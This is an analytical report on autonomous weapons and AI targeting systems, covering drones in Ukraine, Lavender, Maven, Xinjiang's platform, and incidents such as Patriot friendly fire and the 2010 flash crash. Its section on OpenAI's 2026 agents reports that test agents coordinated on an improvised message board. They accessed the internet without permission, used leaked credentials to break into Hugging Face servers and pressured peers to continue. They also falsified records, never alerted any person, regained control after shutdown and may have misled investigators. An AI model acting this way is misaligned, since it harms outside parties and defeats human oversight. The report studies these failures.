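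The investigation does not show that the drones acted as a swarm. Six drones that send no signals could still coordinate by watching each other, as V2Us do, but nobody has reported coloured wings or any sign that one drone reacted to another. The attack is evidence about autonomous weapons, but it may have been an ordinary salvo rather than a swarm.

Bondar told the New York Times that this would be the first documented case of civilian deaths from a Russian drone with such a system. Her April report had already mentioned civilian casualties from the V2U. Both statements can be true if the earlier casualties were injuries, or if no one could show that software had selected the target.

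#### The 2024 test near Bakhmut

In June 2026 the Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy said that in 2024 his side had sent ten quadcopters towards the front near Bakhmut in what he called "Terminator mode". *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) quotes him as saying that there was no connection to the drones and no video, and that "Everything it sees will be killed". People later flew other drones over the area and concluded that the ten had destroyed a truck and killed "a couple of soldiers".

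Kokhanovskyy had little reason to invent an act that his own government's rules forbid. But Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that he wants those rules changed and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones. The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. McAuliffe also notes reports that the drones were preprogrammed, which raises doubts about whether they selected any targets. Many things could have killed the soldiers and burnt the truck near Bakhmut in 2024. The later flights could show that the soldiers were dead, but not which weapon had killed them or whether they had been fighting, fleeing or trying to surrender.

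The accounts that call the ten drones a swarm do not show that the drones communicated with one another after their link to the operators was cut. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov said Ukraine had since tested another drone that chooses targets without a radio link, in strikes on Crimea. He gave no date and said Ukraine had not mass-produced the drone. Nobody has reported deaths from those strikes.

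### Missing records

When a person flies a drone by video, the attack normally leaves investigators with evidence, such as a camera recording, a log of commands, or an operator they can question. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) warns that a drone without a data link may leave none of this. Investigators then can't easily determine whether an attack was lawful or who was responsible, and the side that launched it can more easily deny it.

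Bondar's report describes footage that ZALA Aero, a Russian manufacturer, published of its Lancet drone striking a Ukrainian naval drone. Reports credited the Lancet's AI with the strike, but Ukrainian specialists studied the Lancet's manoeuvres and concluded that a person had probably been flying it to the end. The footage let them challenge a probably exaggerated claim of autonomy instead of relying on the manufacturer's account.

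In Zaporizhzhia, investigators had to work from wreckage. From the drone's code, they could determine what kinds of object it was built to attack, but not what it detected in its last seconds, whether it had already selected a tank, or why it hit a wall. They could read the code only because it was unencrypted. Without it, they would have had only a drone with no antenna, which could also have been a weapon on a fixed route.

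An attack by a swarm is harder to investigate than an attack by a single drone. If twelve drones attacked a bus, an investigator would need to know which drone first labelled it a target, which ones accepted that label, and whether any drone with a better view classified it differently. The records would be spread across all twelve drones, and those nearest the target would destroy their copies when they exploded. Each drone could transmit its records before it strikes, but that requires a working radio link, which the later V2U doesn't have.

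## Surveillance networks that select targets

Most of the drones observed in Ukraine either take their targets from an operator or look for them with their own cameras. Much larger surveillance networks already use phone records, satellite images and video from a whole region to list people and objects to attack, and pass those lists to officers. A swarm of thousands of drones would need more targets than its operators could find by hand, and would most likely get them from such a network.

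### From data to a list

A targeting network collects data, matches it to people and objects, and scores each one by how closely it resembles known targets. Those that score above a threshold go on a list. A reviewer checks the list, and a commander, an aircrew or a police officer acts on it.

One wrong match can pass through all of these stages even if every later stage works as its designers intended. Suppose a militant gives his old phone to his brother. The phone masts record its location correctly, but the database still lists the militant as its user. The phone's past contacts produce a score above the threshold, and the reviewer sees the militant's name and contacts. The bomb then hits the brother's home.

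The reviewer can't find this mistake by studying the file more closely, because the name, the location and the contacts all depend on the same match and agree with one another whether or not it is right. This is a common-mode error, so ten reviewers with the same file would be little better than one. Catching it requires information that doesn't depend on the match, such as live video of the person carrying the phone or a source who knows the family.

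### Thresholds and base rates

The number of people a network wrongly marks depends on both the quality of its scoring and how rare the real targets are (the base rate). Suppose a region has one million adults, of whom 20,000, or 2%, are fighters. At a middle threshold, the network marks 80% of the fighters, or 16,000 people, and only 1% of the other 980,000 adults, or 9,800 people. Even with that low error rate, 38% of the people on the list are not fighters. These numbers and those in the table are invented.

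| Threshold (invented figures) | Fighters marked | Others marked | Share of the list that is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 (50%) | 980 (0.1%) | 9% |
| Middle | 16,000 (80%) | 9,800 (1%) | 38% |
| Low | 19,000 (95%) | 49,000 (5%) | 72% |

The names that a lower threshold adds are wrong much more often than those on the list as a whole. Lowering the threshold from high to middle adds 14,820 names, of which 60% are wrong, and lowering it from middle to low adds another 42,200, of which 93% are wrong.

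A badly chosen test can hide all this. If developers test the middle threshold on 1,000 fighters and 1,000 other people, the network marks 800 of the fighters and 10 of the others, so nearly 99% of its marks are right. In the region, the same software with the same threshold gets 38% of its marks wrong, because other people outnumber fighters there by 49 to 1.

### Lavender in Gaza

*'Lavender'* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, draws on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers to describe such a list. They said a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. It learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, then gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100. A 2021 book by the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit,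 proposes a very similar system, in which being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant or changing phones every few months could raise a person's rating.

The officers said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of the marked people by hand and judged 90% of them correctly marked. The army then let officers adopt the list without examining the evidence behind each name. If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 people on the list, about 3,700 did not belong to either group's military wing.

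The true number could easily have been higher. One senior officer said that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold". In the invented example, that change adds the least reliable names. A sample checked at one threshold cannot give the error rate at another. The definition of a militant was also loose. A source who worked with the data science team said the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry and civil defence workers. Software trained on them will flag people who communicate as they do, and anyone checking the results by hand with the same definition would count those people as correct.

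The senior officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, enough to check that the person was a man. At that speed, one reviewer could get through 37,000 names in about 206 hours, compared with 18,500 hours at half an hour per name. Because the army assumed that the military wings had no female members, the check could catch a woman whom Lavender had marked by mistake, but not a man who had someone else's phone. The officer said most of the errors came from phones passed to a son, a brother or a stranger.

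Other software, reportedly called Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a marked person entered their family home. One officer said he had added about 1,200 people to the tracking system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen. Two officers said that in the first weeks the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. In December 2024 the New York Times separately reported an order, issued on the first day of the war, that let officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in a strike.

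The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) deny most of this. They told The Guardian that they use no AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. They described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the military may attack, and said that analysts must independently verify each target.

The denial is hard to reconcile with a 2023 lecture by the head of Unit 8200's AI centre. He described a tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants, and said that his unit sets the threshold but people make the final decisions. The IDF's account may differ from the officers' partly because the IDF describes its orders, while the officers describe what they did. An order to verify every target can remain in force while officers under pressure to produce more targets spend 20 seconds on each.

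Human Rights Watch (2024) studied the lecture and believes the tool was Lavender or something built on the same technology. The method, positive unlabelled learning, trains software on data about known or suspected militants and a much larger group of people whose status nobody has confirmed. Because the training data includes no confirmed civilians, developers cannot directly count how often the software marks a civilian as a militant. Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the military uses a tool that works like Where's Daddy?, but could not document when or where the military used any of these tools.

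RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, written about nine months into the war, notes that outsiders can't fully check +972's claims without access to the systems. It still concludes that the military used AI more for speed than for accuracy. There is strong evidence that Israel has a tool for scoring people, because one of its commanders described it in public. The figures of 37,000 names, 90% and 20 seconds come from a handful of unnamed officers, although they had used the system and one of them defended it.

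### Maven and Delta

The US military's Maven Smart System handles buildings, vehicles and weapons as well as people. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and the American data company Palantir now runs the main platform. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the system combines sensor data, satellite images and intelligence on enemy troops with the locations of US forces. Katrina Manson, who has written a book on the project, compares the display to "Google Earth for war" in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* (2026). Each dot on the map has details such as its coordinates, elevation and whether it marks a friend or foe. Once someone selects a threat, the software compares the available weapons and gives a commander options.

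A Pentagon official said Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). The growth came during the war with Iran, which began on 28 February. The United States and Israel struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and another official credited Maven with helping US forces strike 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day. *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (News, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Maven, working with Anthropic's language model Claude, proposed hundreds of targets before the war, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The totals don't show how many of the 13,000 targets came from the software rather than from ordinary intelligence work.

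Claims about the time saved come largely from people with a reason to make them. Palantir's chief executive talks of cutting the time between detecting a target and destroying it from hours to seconds. Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* reports that the time needed to deliver targeting information fell from 12 hours to under a minute, but cites no source. Palantir's chief technology officer said that 50 to 100 people took six months to plan for about 1,000 targets in the 2003 Iraq war, while one person handled twice as many in two weeks for Iran. By his figures, the labour per target fell at least a thousandfold, and one person working 40 hours a week would have had 2.4 minutes for each target.

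These figures measure different things (a message, a campaign plan, a whole attack), and none measures how long a person spends checking whether the target is real. A network could shorten an attack by moving data faster, leaving the reviewer as much time as before, or by cutting the review.

Preventing the worst known error of the Iran war would have required different data as well as more time. A US missile probably hit a primary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 165 people, most of them girls. Money.bg's Bulgarian article *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели* cites unnamed sources who said preliminary findings traced the strike to outdated coordinates from the Defense Intelligence Agency. Public satellite images showed that the school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, with bright murals on its walls. A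 reviewer who looked only at the agency's entry would have seen a valid military target. The Pentagon was investigating whether Maven played any part, so the case shows the danger of outdated data in targeting but is not yet evidence against Maven.

An earlier case ties Maven more closely to the choice of target. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that during the 2019 raid on the leader of Islamic State in Syria, Maven's software detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. The men inside were farm workers on their way home. Two died, and the survivor, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. The software correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander also needed to know who was in it, which detection alone could not establish.

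Ukraine's Delta is also a shared map, on which troops combine drone video, satellite images, sensor data and reports from people on the ground. Volunteers and soldiers started it, and the government formally adopted it in 2023. Users can open it on a laptop, tablet or phone, so people close to the fighting can read the map and add to it. A unit that can see a vehicle may therefore correct another unit's report, a safeguard that a central list lacks. But copied reports can still be mistaken for independent sightings unless each entry shows its original source.

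### The Xinjiang platform

China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform picks out people in the Xinjiang region for police to investigate, and some of them end up in detention camps. For Human Rights Watch's 2019 report *China's Algorithms of Repression*, the German security company Cure53 reverse-engineered the phone app that officials use with the platform. The platform gathers data from cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and officials who visit people's homes.

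Much of the platform appears to run on simple rules, such as prompting an officer to investigate when a car's driver is not its registered owner. People can also draw attention by using more electricity than normal, leaving their registered area without permission, or using any of 51 internet tools, including WhatsApp. Human Rights Watch could not examine the central system and does not know whether it uses more advanced methods, but these rules are enough to flag huge numbers of people. Most of the behaviour they flag has no clear connection with terrorism, so better cameras or cleaner data would only make the platform better at finding people who have done nothing wrong.

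Review here differs from review in Gaza because the platform sends an officer to question the person or their relatives, and the officer can learn things that are not in the database. In principle, the officer can therefore check the suspicion independently, which a reviewer at a screen cannot do. However, the app scores officials on how well they complete their tasks, and the authorities also detain officials they consider disloyal. An officer therefore takes a personal risk by clearing a flagged person but not by confirming the suspicion.

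In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked bulletin with figures for one week in June 2017. The platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang that week. Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training" and criminally detained another 706, a total of 67% of those flagged. This rate doesn't show that the flags were accurate, because the same government wrote the rules, set the officers' incentives and decided who counted as dangerous.

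### Whether better data spares civilians

Supporters of targeting networks argue that a commander who knows more can kill fewer civilians. An up-to-date map could show a school beside a barracks or a block where families remain, and the commander could then wait, choose a smaller bomb or call off the strike. Software also doesn't act out of anger, and the senior officer who described the 20-second checks said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

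Israel's evacuation map could have protected people. It divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used the locations of more than a million phones to colour each block by how many of its residents had left. But locations estimated from phone masts are imprecise, and Israel had cut the power lines that people needed to charge their phones. A family whose phones had died would look much like one that had left. Human Rights Watch warns that commanders could wrongly conclude that an area held few civilians. They would then tend to underestimate the danger to civilians from a strike.

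The US military introduced Maven's software in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi finds no evidence that it reduced civilian harm, which rose afterward. This challenges the supporters' claim, but it doesn't show that Maven caused the rise, because the United States had also loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, which could have increased the harm by itself.

A fair test would compare strikes with and without the software under the same rules, against similar targets and in similarly crowded places. It would need casualty counts from outside the military, which can differ from official ones. Up to three civilians reportedly died in US strikes in Iraq in 2024 whose targets Maven had helped to identify. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, identified as a 20-year-old student. Researchers would also need to know how many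 proposed targets reviewers rejected.

The test would have to count total deaths as well as deaths per strike. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a network halves civilian deaths per strike from 0.4 to 0.2 but raises strikes from 100 to 300 a day. Daily civilian deaths would rise from 40 to 60. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US official, says that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. If he is right, extra strikes could cancel much of the benefit of better data without bringing the war closer to an end.

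### The missing link to swarms

None of the accounts of Lavender, Maven and the Xinjiang platform discussed here describes a network that passes targets directly to an autonomous swarm. In each, a person comes between the list and the action, even if only for 20 seconds. The army that uses Delta also flies small swarms, but an operator gives the Swarmer and Pasika drones their targets or search zones, which may or may not come from Delta. A network that sends targets to a swarm without a person in between therefore remains a conjecture.

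The best-documented drones that choose their own targets aren't connected to surveillance networks. Russia's later V2U has no radio link, so it can't receive an updated target list in flight. A swarm that took targets from a network would need a link that survives jamming.

The step from a target list to a swarm may be shorter on the software side. Maven already produces coordinates, a ranking and a proposed weapon, which is most of what a swarm needs to divide up targets. A person still gives the order to strike. If officers review targets as Abraham's sources described, removing the officers would change the outcome for few of the people on the list. But it would also remove the last chance for someone to stop the whole process on discovering that the list was wrong.

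## Incidents in which linked automated systems went wrong

Nobody has published an official investigation of an armed swarm that went wrong. The closest substitutes are official and first-hand reports on other linked systems: Patriot missile batteries that shot down allied aircraft in 2003, trading programs that crashed a market in 2010, and AI agents that broke into a company's servers in 2026. In each case, the machines did the damage before the people in charge of them understood what was happening.

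### Patriot air defence, Iraq, 2003

Patriot is an American air defence system. Its radar tracks objects, its software classifies them, and it fires interceptor missiles at those it classifies as threats. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, its job was to stop short-range ballistic missiles. It was not generally assigned to shoot down aircraft, but a battery could defend itself against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counts up to 40 American and 22 allied Patriot units in the war.

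According to MIT Technology Review, the operators worked from a screen that showed the computers' conclusions as icons, and the system exchanged coded signals with friendly aircraft to tell them from enemies.

On 23 March, a Patriot battery classified a British Tornado returning from a mission as an anti-radiation missile. Britain's Ministry of Defence later reported that the aircraft had not answered the identification signal and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. The battery was working on its own because some of its communications equipment had not arrived. The crew fired, killing both men in the Tornado.

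Soon afterwards, an American fighter pilot mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site and fired on it. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system had mistakenly tracked the fighter first. The attack hit a radar but hurt nobody.

*2 April.* Another Patriot unit classified a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile and shot it down, killing the pilot.

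Nothing halted either launch, and losing the Tornado did not prevent the loss of the F/A-18 ten days later.

Patriot's error rate was low per flight but high per engagement. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, and Patriot shot down one aircraft for every 20,500 of them. But it engaged only nine enemy missiles, so two of its eleven engagements, or 18%, were against its own side. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory gives the same percentage and reports that the Army considered it unacceptable. Friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to 1, and the board estimates that Patriot units had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. Even if they misjudged only two in a million, those two would make up a large share of what they shot at, a base-rate problem that also affects targeting lists.

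The board found that the identification signals had performed "very poorly", as they had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed them. It also found that the air defence systems shared too little information. In Iraq, the links needed for Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships to exchange data and match up their tracks were missing or weak, and a battery could be "very much alone". Planners tend to assume that this exchange takes place.

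Errors in Iraq went uncorrected for lack of shared information, unlike in the mislabelled bus example, where sharing spread the error. Another radar that had tracked the Tornado all the way home would have provided good evidence that it was not a missile.

The board's other main criticism was that Patriot's operating procedure was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the officers in charge had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of their skills in tracking everything else in the sky had declined. CNAS (2017), a Washington think tank, says the US military should learn from the shootdowns before it fields more autonomous weapons.

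The board recommended giving operators more control, repairing the identification signals and setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft. But it accepted that a heavy missile attack would require automatic operation, because people could not respond fast enough. The right setting therefore depends on conditions that can change from day to day during a war, and someone has to notice when they do. The Patriot batteries were set up for a barrage, but Iraq fired only about one missile every three days that they had to stop.

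The board still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success, because the missiles it engaged caused no deaths or damage. The full report is classified, and the board said there was often too little data to establish the exact causes of the friendly-fire incidents. The public evidence is therefore good on the general weaknesses but weaker on what happened in each battery.

### The market crash of 6 May 2010

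Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), published the best account of the 2010 crash in a joint report that September. The report centres on the E-Mini, a contract traded on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange whose price follows an index of 500 large American companies. The market had already been falling on the day of the crash because of worries about European debt. All times below are in New York time.

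At 2:32 p.m., a large investment company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. It finished the sale in about 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of the same size had taken more than five hours.

*2:41 to 2:44 p.m.* The buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold large positions for long. They had accumulated about 3,300 contracts and began to sell. They traded nearly 140,000 contracts in these minutes, a third of the total volume, and the price fell by about 3%.

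*2:45:13 to 2:45:27 p.m.* With few other buyers left, the high-frequency programs mostly traded with each other. They traded more than 27,000 contracts in 14 seconds, but their combined holdings grew by only about 200.

*2:45:28 p.m.* The exchange's computers automatically paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds.

*2:45:33 p.m.* Trading resumed, and the price steadied and soon began to rise.

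The selling program and the high-frequency programs had formed a feedback loop. Suppose 10,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the selling program sells 900 in the next. If the high-frequency programs start passing contracts among themselves and push the volume to 50,000, the selling program sells 4,500, even though no new investor wants to own them. Each program followed its own rules, and none checked whether the volume came from real demand.

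People watching their screens could see the price collapsing and the volume soaring. High volume normally means that a seller can find buyers, but here it was misleading, because orders to buy the E-Mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

The five-second pause is the best-known success of a circuit breaker, a mechanism that automatically pauses interacting systems when activity passes a set limit. It gave buyers time to return without anyone having to find the cause, and the price rose even though the original program kept selling until about 2:51. Since this happened only once, nobody can be sure that the price would have kept falling without the pause, but the timing makes it likely that the pause helped.

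The pause covered only the E-Mini and did not stop the disruption in individual shares. Many automated traders had withdrawn from that market, and some orders could be filled only at token prices that nobody had expected to trade at. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. Some shares sold for a cent. The exchanges later cancelled those trades, and within weeks the SEC approved pauses for individual shares as well.

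The regulators' account of the cause is incomplete. In 2015, US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, with contributing to the crash by placing large orders he meant to cancel. He later pleaded guilty to fraud and to placing such orders. His orders may have been another source of false information, but his case doesn't change the record of how the programs reacted to one another.

#### Why nobody can pause a battle

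An exchange can pause trading because every order must pass through its computers, and traders must accept its rules in order to trade. The pause stops all traders at the same moment, so nobody loses by stopping first, and the exchange can cancel the worst trades afterwards.

Two states at war have no equivalent, because neither side's drones are controlled by a computer that both sides accept. Nor can anyone cancel a strike that has already killed people. Each side could build a circuit breaker into its own swarm, but if only one side stops, its forces are exposed, and neither can easily check whether the other has really stopped or is reloading. An enemy that learned what triggers the pause could also set it off on purpose.

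Within one army or alliance, the comparison with an exchange works better. The Patriot batteries and the aircraft they shot down belonged to the same coalition, whose commanders had the authority to order every battery to hold fire after the first mistake. A pause would still have to be much longer than five seconds, because an officer would need minutes to find out what a swarm had attacked and why, whereas traders' programs could resume buying almost at once. The drones would drain their power in the meantime.

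### OpenAI's agents, July 2026

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests how well its models can break into computer systems. In one test, ExploitGym, each agent receives software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve hidden text. OpenAI runs the test with some safeguards switched off to measure what a model can do. It intended each agent to work alone, without internet access.

In July 2026 about 1,200 of these agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI had not planned to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. OpenAI published a technical report and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). *Brief independent investigation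 of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside source. It was written by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI.

On 12 May, during training, an agent that lacked a file left a note on an internal service that supplied agents with software, asking other agents for the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, which turned the service into a message board.

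*Late May.* An OpenAI team noticed an agent using the board and saw cases of forbidden internet access.

On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using the improvised board. According to OpenAI's technical report, the staff on call advised that stopping the test was unnecessary.

*4 to 7 July.* The agents produced so much traffic that the service went down. Responders found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. They rebuilt it and closed the weaknesses they knew about, which also wiped the board. The leaders of the response did not realize that the agents had been communicating with one another. The tests resumed on 7 July.

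On 8 July, one of the tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched could not solve its task, so it set up a new message board and asked for help. Within three hours, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages.

*10 July.* An agent found working Hugging Face credentials that their owners had left exposed on the internet, and shared them on the board.

Early in the morning on 11 July, an agent extracted data from a Hugging Face server. Hundreds of others stopped what they were doing and joined in. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board in this period took part in the attack.

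*12 July.* At about 01:30 UTC, many of the agents stopped running at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but think some outside process ended the agents' runs.

*13 July.* Hugging Face locked out those that remained. It announced the break-in three days later.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, another security alert at OpenAI pointed to unusual activity in its own systems. Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. It had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, which is how OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI made the incident public on 21 July.

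By then the agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four of its private code collections. OpenAI learned of its role nine days after the attack began in earnest and eight weeks after one of its teams had first seen the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them.

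#### How the agents coordinated

The agents had a strong reason to look for help, because the test's 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those that agents discussed on the board. Many agents concluded, often correctly, that their task was impossible, and looked for other ways to get a passing score.

The agents divided the work. Some searched for credentials, some studied the test itself, and others assigned jobs or kept shared tools running. One agent with a large computing budget took over the notes of the agent that had started the board and sent out hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of the board's total while it was active. Agents that received these assignments often passed parts of them on. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that could be traced back to it. The group had begun without a leader, and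 this agent became one, at least for a time, without OpenAI giving it that role.

The agents also developed rules. They marked some resources as owned, asked one another to hold off on certain actions, and let others veto plans. At least two agents independently invented personal mailboxes, and others copied the idea. Shared conventions had already appeared in laboratory groups of up to 200 agents, but the rules here were more complicated and arose in a much larger group.

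The agents did not always coordinate well. One gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky step, and went ahead when none replied. Another ignored requests to pause, and its traffic blocked the other agents. After one agent accidentally posted under another's name and triggered an unwanted response, some agents began to sign important messages cryptographically, but at least one seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

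Much of this effort rested on a mistake. Many agents already had an answer that would have passed. They had read about the test online and believed that the scoring would also check how they had found the answer, but OpenAI's version did not. Messages between the agents spread this false belief and made them surer of it, and hundreds spent days trying to get around the nonexistent check. This common-mode error led the group to attack an outside company. Wijk and colleagues used AI software to sort the stated reasons of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, and it classified 97 of them as looking for information about the scoring.

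Some agents gave up their own chances for the group. A few looked for agents with little computing budget left and asked them to run experiments that would probably ruin those agents' own tasks. When one hesitated, another pressed it to keep its promise because the result would help hundreds. One agent volunteered for a test that might shut it down and never reported back, and the others warned everyone not to repeat the test. Many of the volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed the scoring would disqualify them anyway. That belief helps explain their behaviour, though agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit.

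#### Refusals, and why nobody told a person

Many agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack went beyond their task. One refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. Another held back from deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines but kept using the stolen credentials. One agent asked the board whether it could email a researcher to request access to a dataset. Another vetoed the plan as manipulation, and the first agent dropped it.

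Such restraint was rare. One agent noted that the attack was out of scope, then reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." This resembles the conformity bias that multi-agent researchers warn about. In another case, an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, and a second agent told it to go ahead and gave it six minutes.

A search of about 1,300 records found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person, and no agent alerted anyone. Some reasoned that reporting was not part of their task, and others saw no way to reach a person. A few instead raised the alarm on the message board, which was used by the same group that was carrying out the attack. A clear reporting channel would be an easy improvement but not enough, because these agents did not look for one.

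OpenAI describes the incident as an outlier. The agents lacked the instructions and filters that its products have, and in its later tests those instructions cut attacks on outside systems by more than 99%. That is a good reason not to assume that ordinary users' agents behave this way. It is less reassuring about armed swarms, because OpenAI had trained the research model to persist and to work with other agents, qualities a military would also want in a swarm.

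#### What the investigators could see

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its models for the analysis, a benefit they value at about $400,000. They received about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and estimate that these cover just over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. They could not run the main model themselves.

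OpenAI set the period that Wijk and colleagues examined, in practice 7 to 13 July, and could remove any non-public information from their report. They say that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions was cut. They also admit that worry about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions. OpenAI's handling of the warnings was outside their scope. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes that the period was narrow. The public depends on OpenAI's own account of the missed alerts in May and June.

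The investigators could read only a small part of the material, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, do most of the analysis. They found many errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the records contained entries that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small tests. The headline numbers are probably sound, because the investigators could check samples of messages against the records. The accounts of why agents acted as they did are less certain, because a person could verify only some of them.

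### Speed, shared information and means of stopping

| Incident | Speed | Shared information | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot, 2003 | About a minute for the decision to fire at the Tornado | Too little; a battery relied mostly on its own radar | Nothing stopped either launch |
| Market crash, 2010 | More than 5% in four and a half minutes | One stream of prices and volumes, which misled the programs | A five-second automatic pause |
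| OpenAI's agents, 2026 | Hundreds joined within hours; the attack lasted about three days | A message board that spread discoveries and a false belief | Many runs ended for an unknown reason; Hugging Face locked out the rest |

Speed was the main obstacle in the first two incidents but not in the last. The Patriot crew had a minute, and no trader could have intervened in the 14 seconds before the pause. OpenAI's staff had weeks, during which they received alerts, looked at the right system and let the tests continue because they thought they were dealing with an ordinary security fault. A faster alarm would not have helped much unless the person who received it knew what the activity meant and had the authority to stop it. OpenAI says that its new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, which is plausible, but earlier alerts had also reached its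 staff in time. Under a new rule, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, which addresses the weakness more directly.

Sharing more information would probably have saved the aircraft, because a second radar would have given a Patriot crew an independent observation. Sharing made the other two incidents worse because the trading volume and the agents' belief about the scoring came largely from within the group. Each unit that reacted to them made them look more convincing to the rest.

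The circuit breaker worked partly because nobody had to understand the problem first. It reacted to price movements and stopped every program in that market. OpenAI's responders had to find the faulty part first, and when they cleared the message board in early July, the agents had a new one within two days. Stopping individual agents did not solve the problem either. On 19 July, agents running on a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator control. To stop such a group, an operator has to shut down the units and their means of communication, and remove whatever data they have stored. In a drone swarm, that data might include target lists that replacement drones would download on arrival.

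None of these incidents can show how often such failures happen. The Patriot figures come closest because they include the number of engagements, but there were only eleven. If each engagement carried the same independent risk, two errors in eleven would be compatible with a true error rate from about 2% to 52% (a 95% confidence interval). The market crash was one failure among thousands of trading days, in a market whose programs and rules were constantly changing.

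The numbers for OpenAI's agents are larger but no more useful for this purpose. About 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents joined the board, roughly 6% at most. They joined because others were already there, so their decisions were not independent and count as one event. If a single agent had not asked for help, the total might have been very different, or another agent might have asked an hour later.

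Published incidents are also a biased sample. The public hears about a failure when it destroys an aircraft, moves a market or damages another company. The agents' message board of May and June is not reported to have harmed any outsider, and OpenAI described it publicly only after the July attack led investigators to look back. Other companies and armed forces may have had similar failures that they never noticed or disclosed. They may also have run many large groups of agents or drones without trouble, and those would not appear in any incident report.

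## Expert warnings and the case against them

Because there have been so few incidents, both the people who warn about large armed swarms and those who want to build them rely mostly on argument. Nobody can test their conclusions yet, but many of their premises concern past events in Ukraine, in Gaza or on OpenAI's computers.

### Armies that cannot refuse

Dario Amodei, in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), argues that AI could let a handful of people seize a country, or keep hold of one, by force. Amodei is the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

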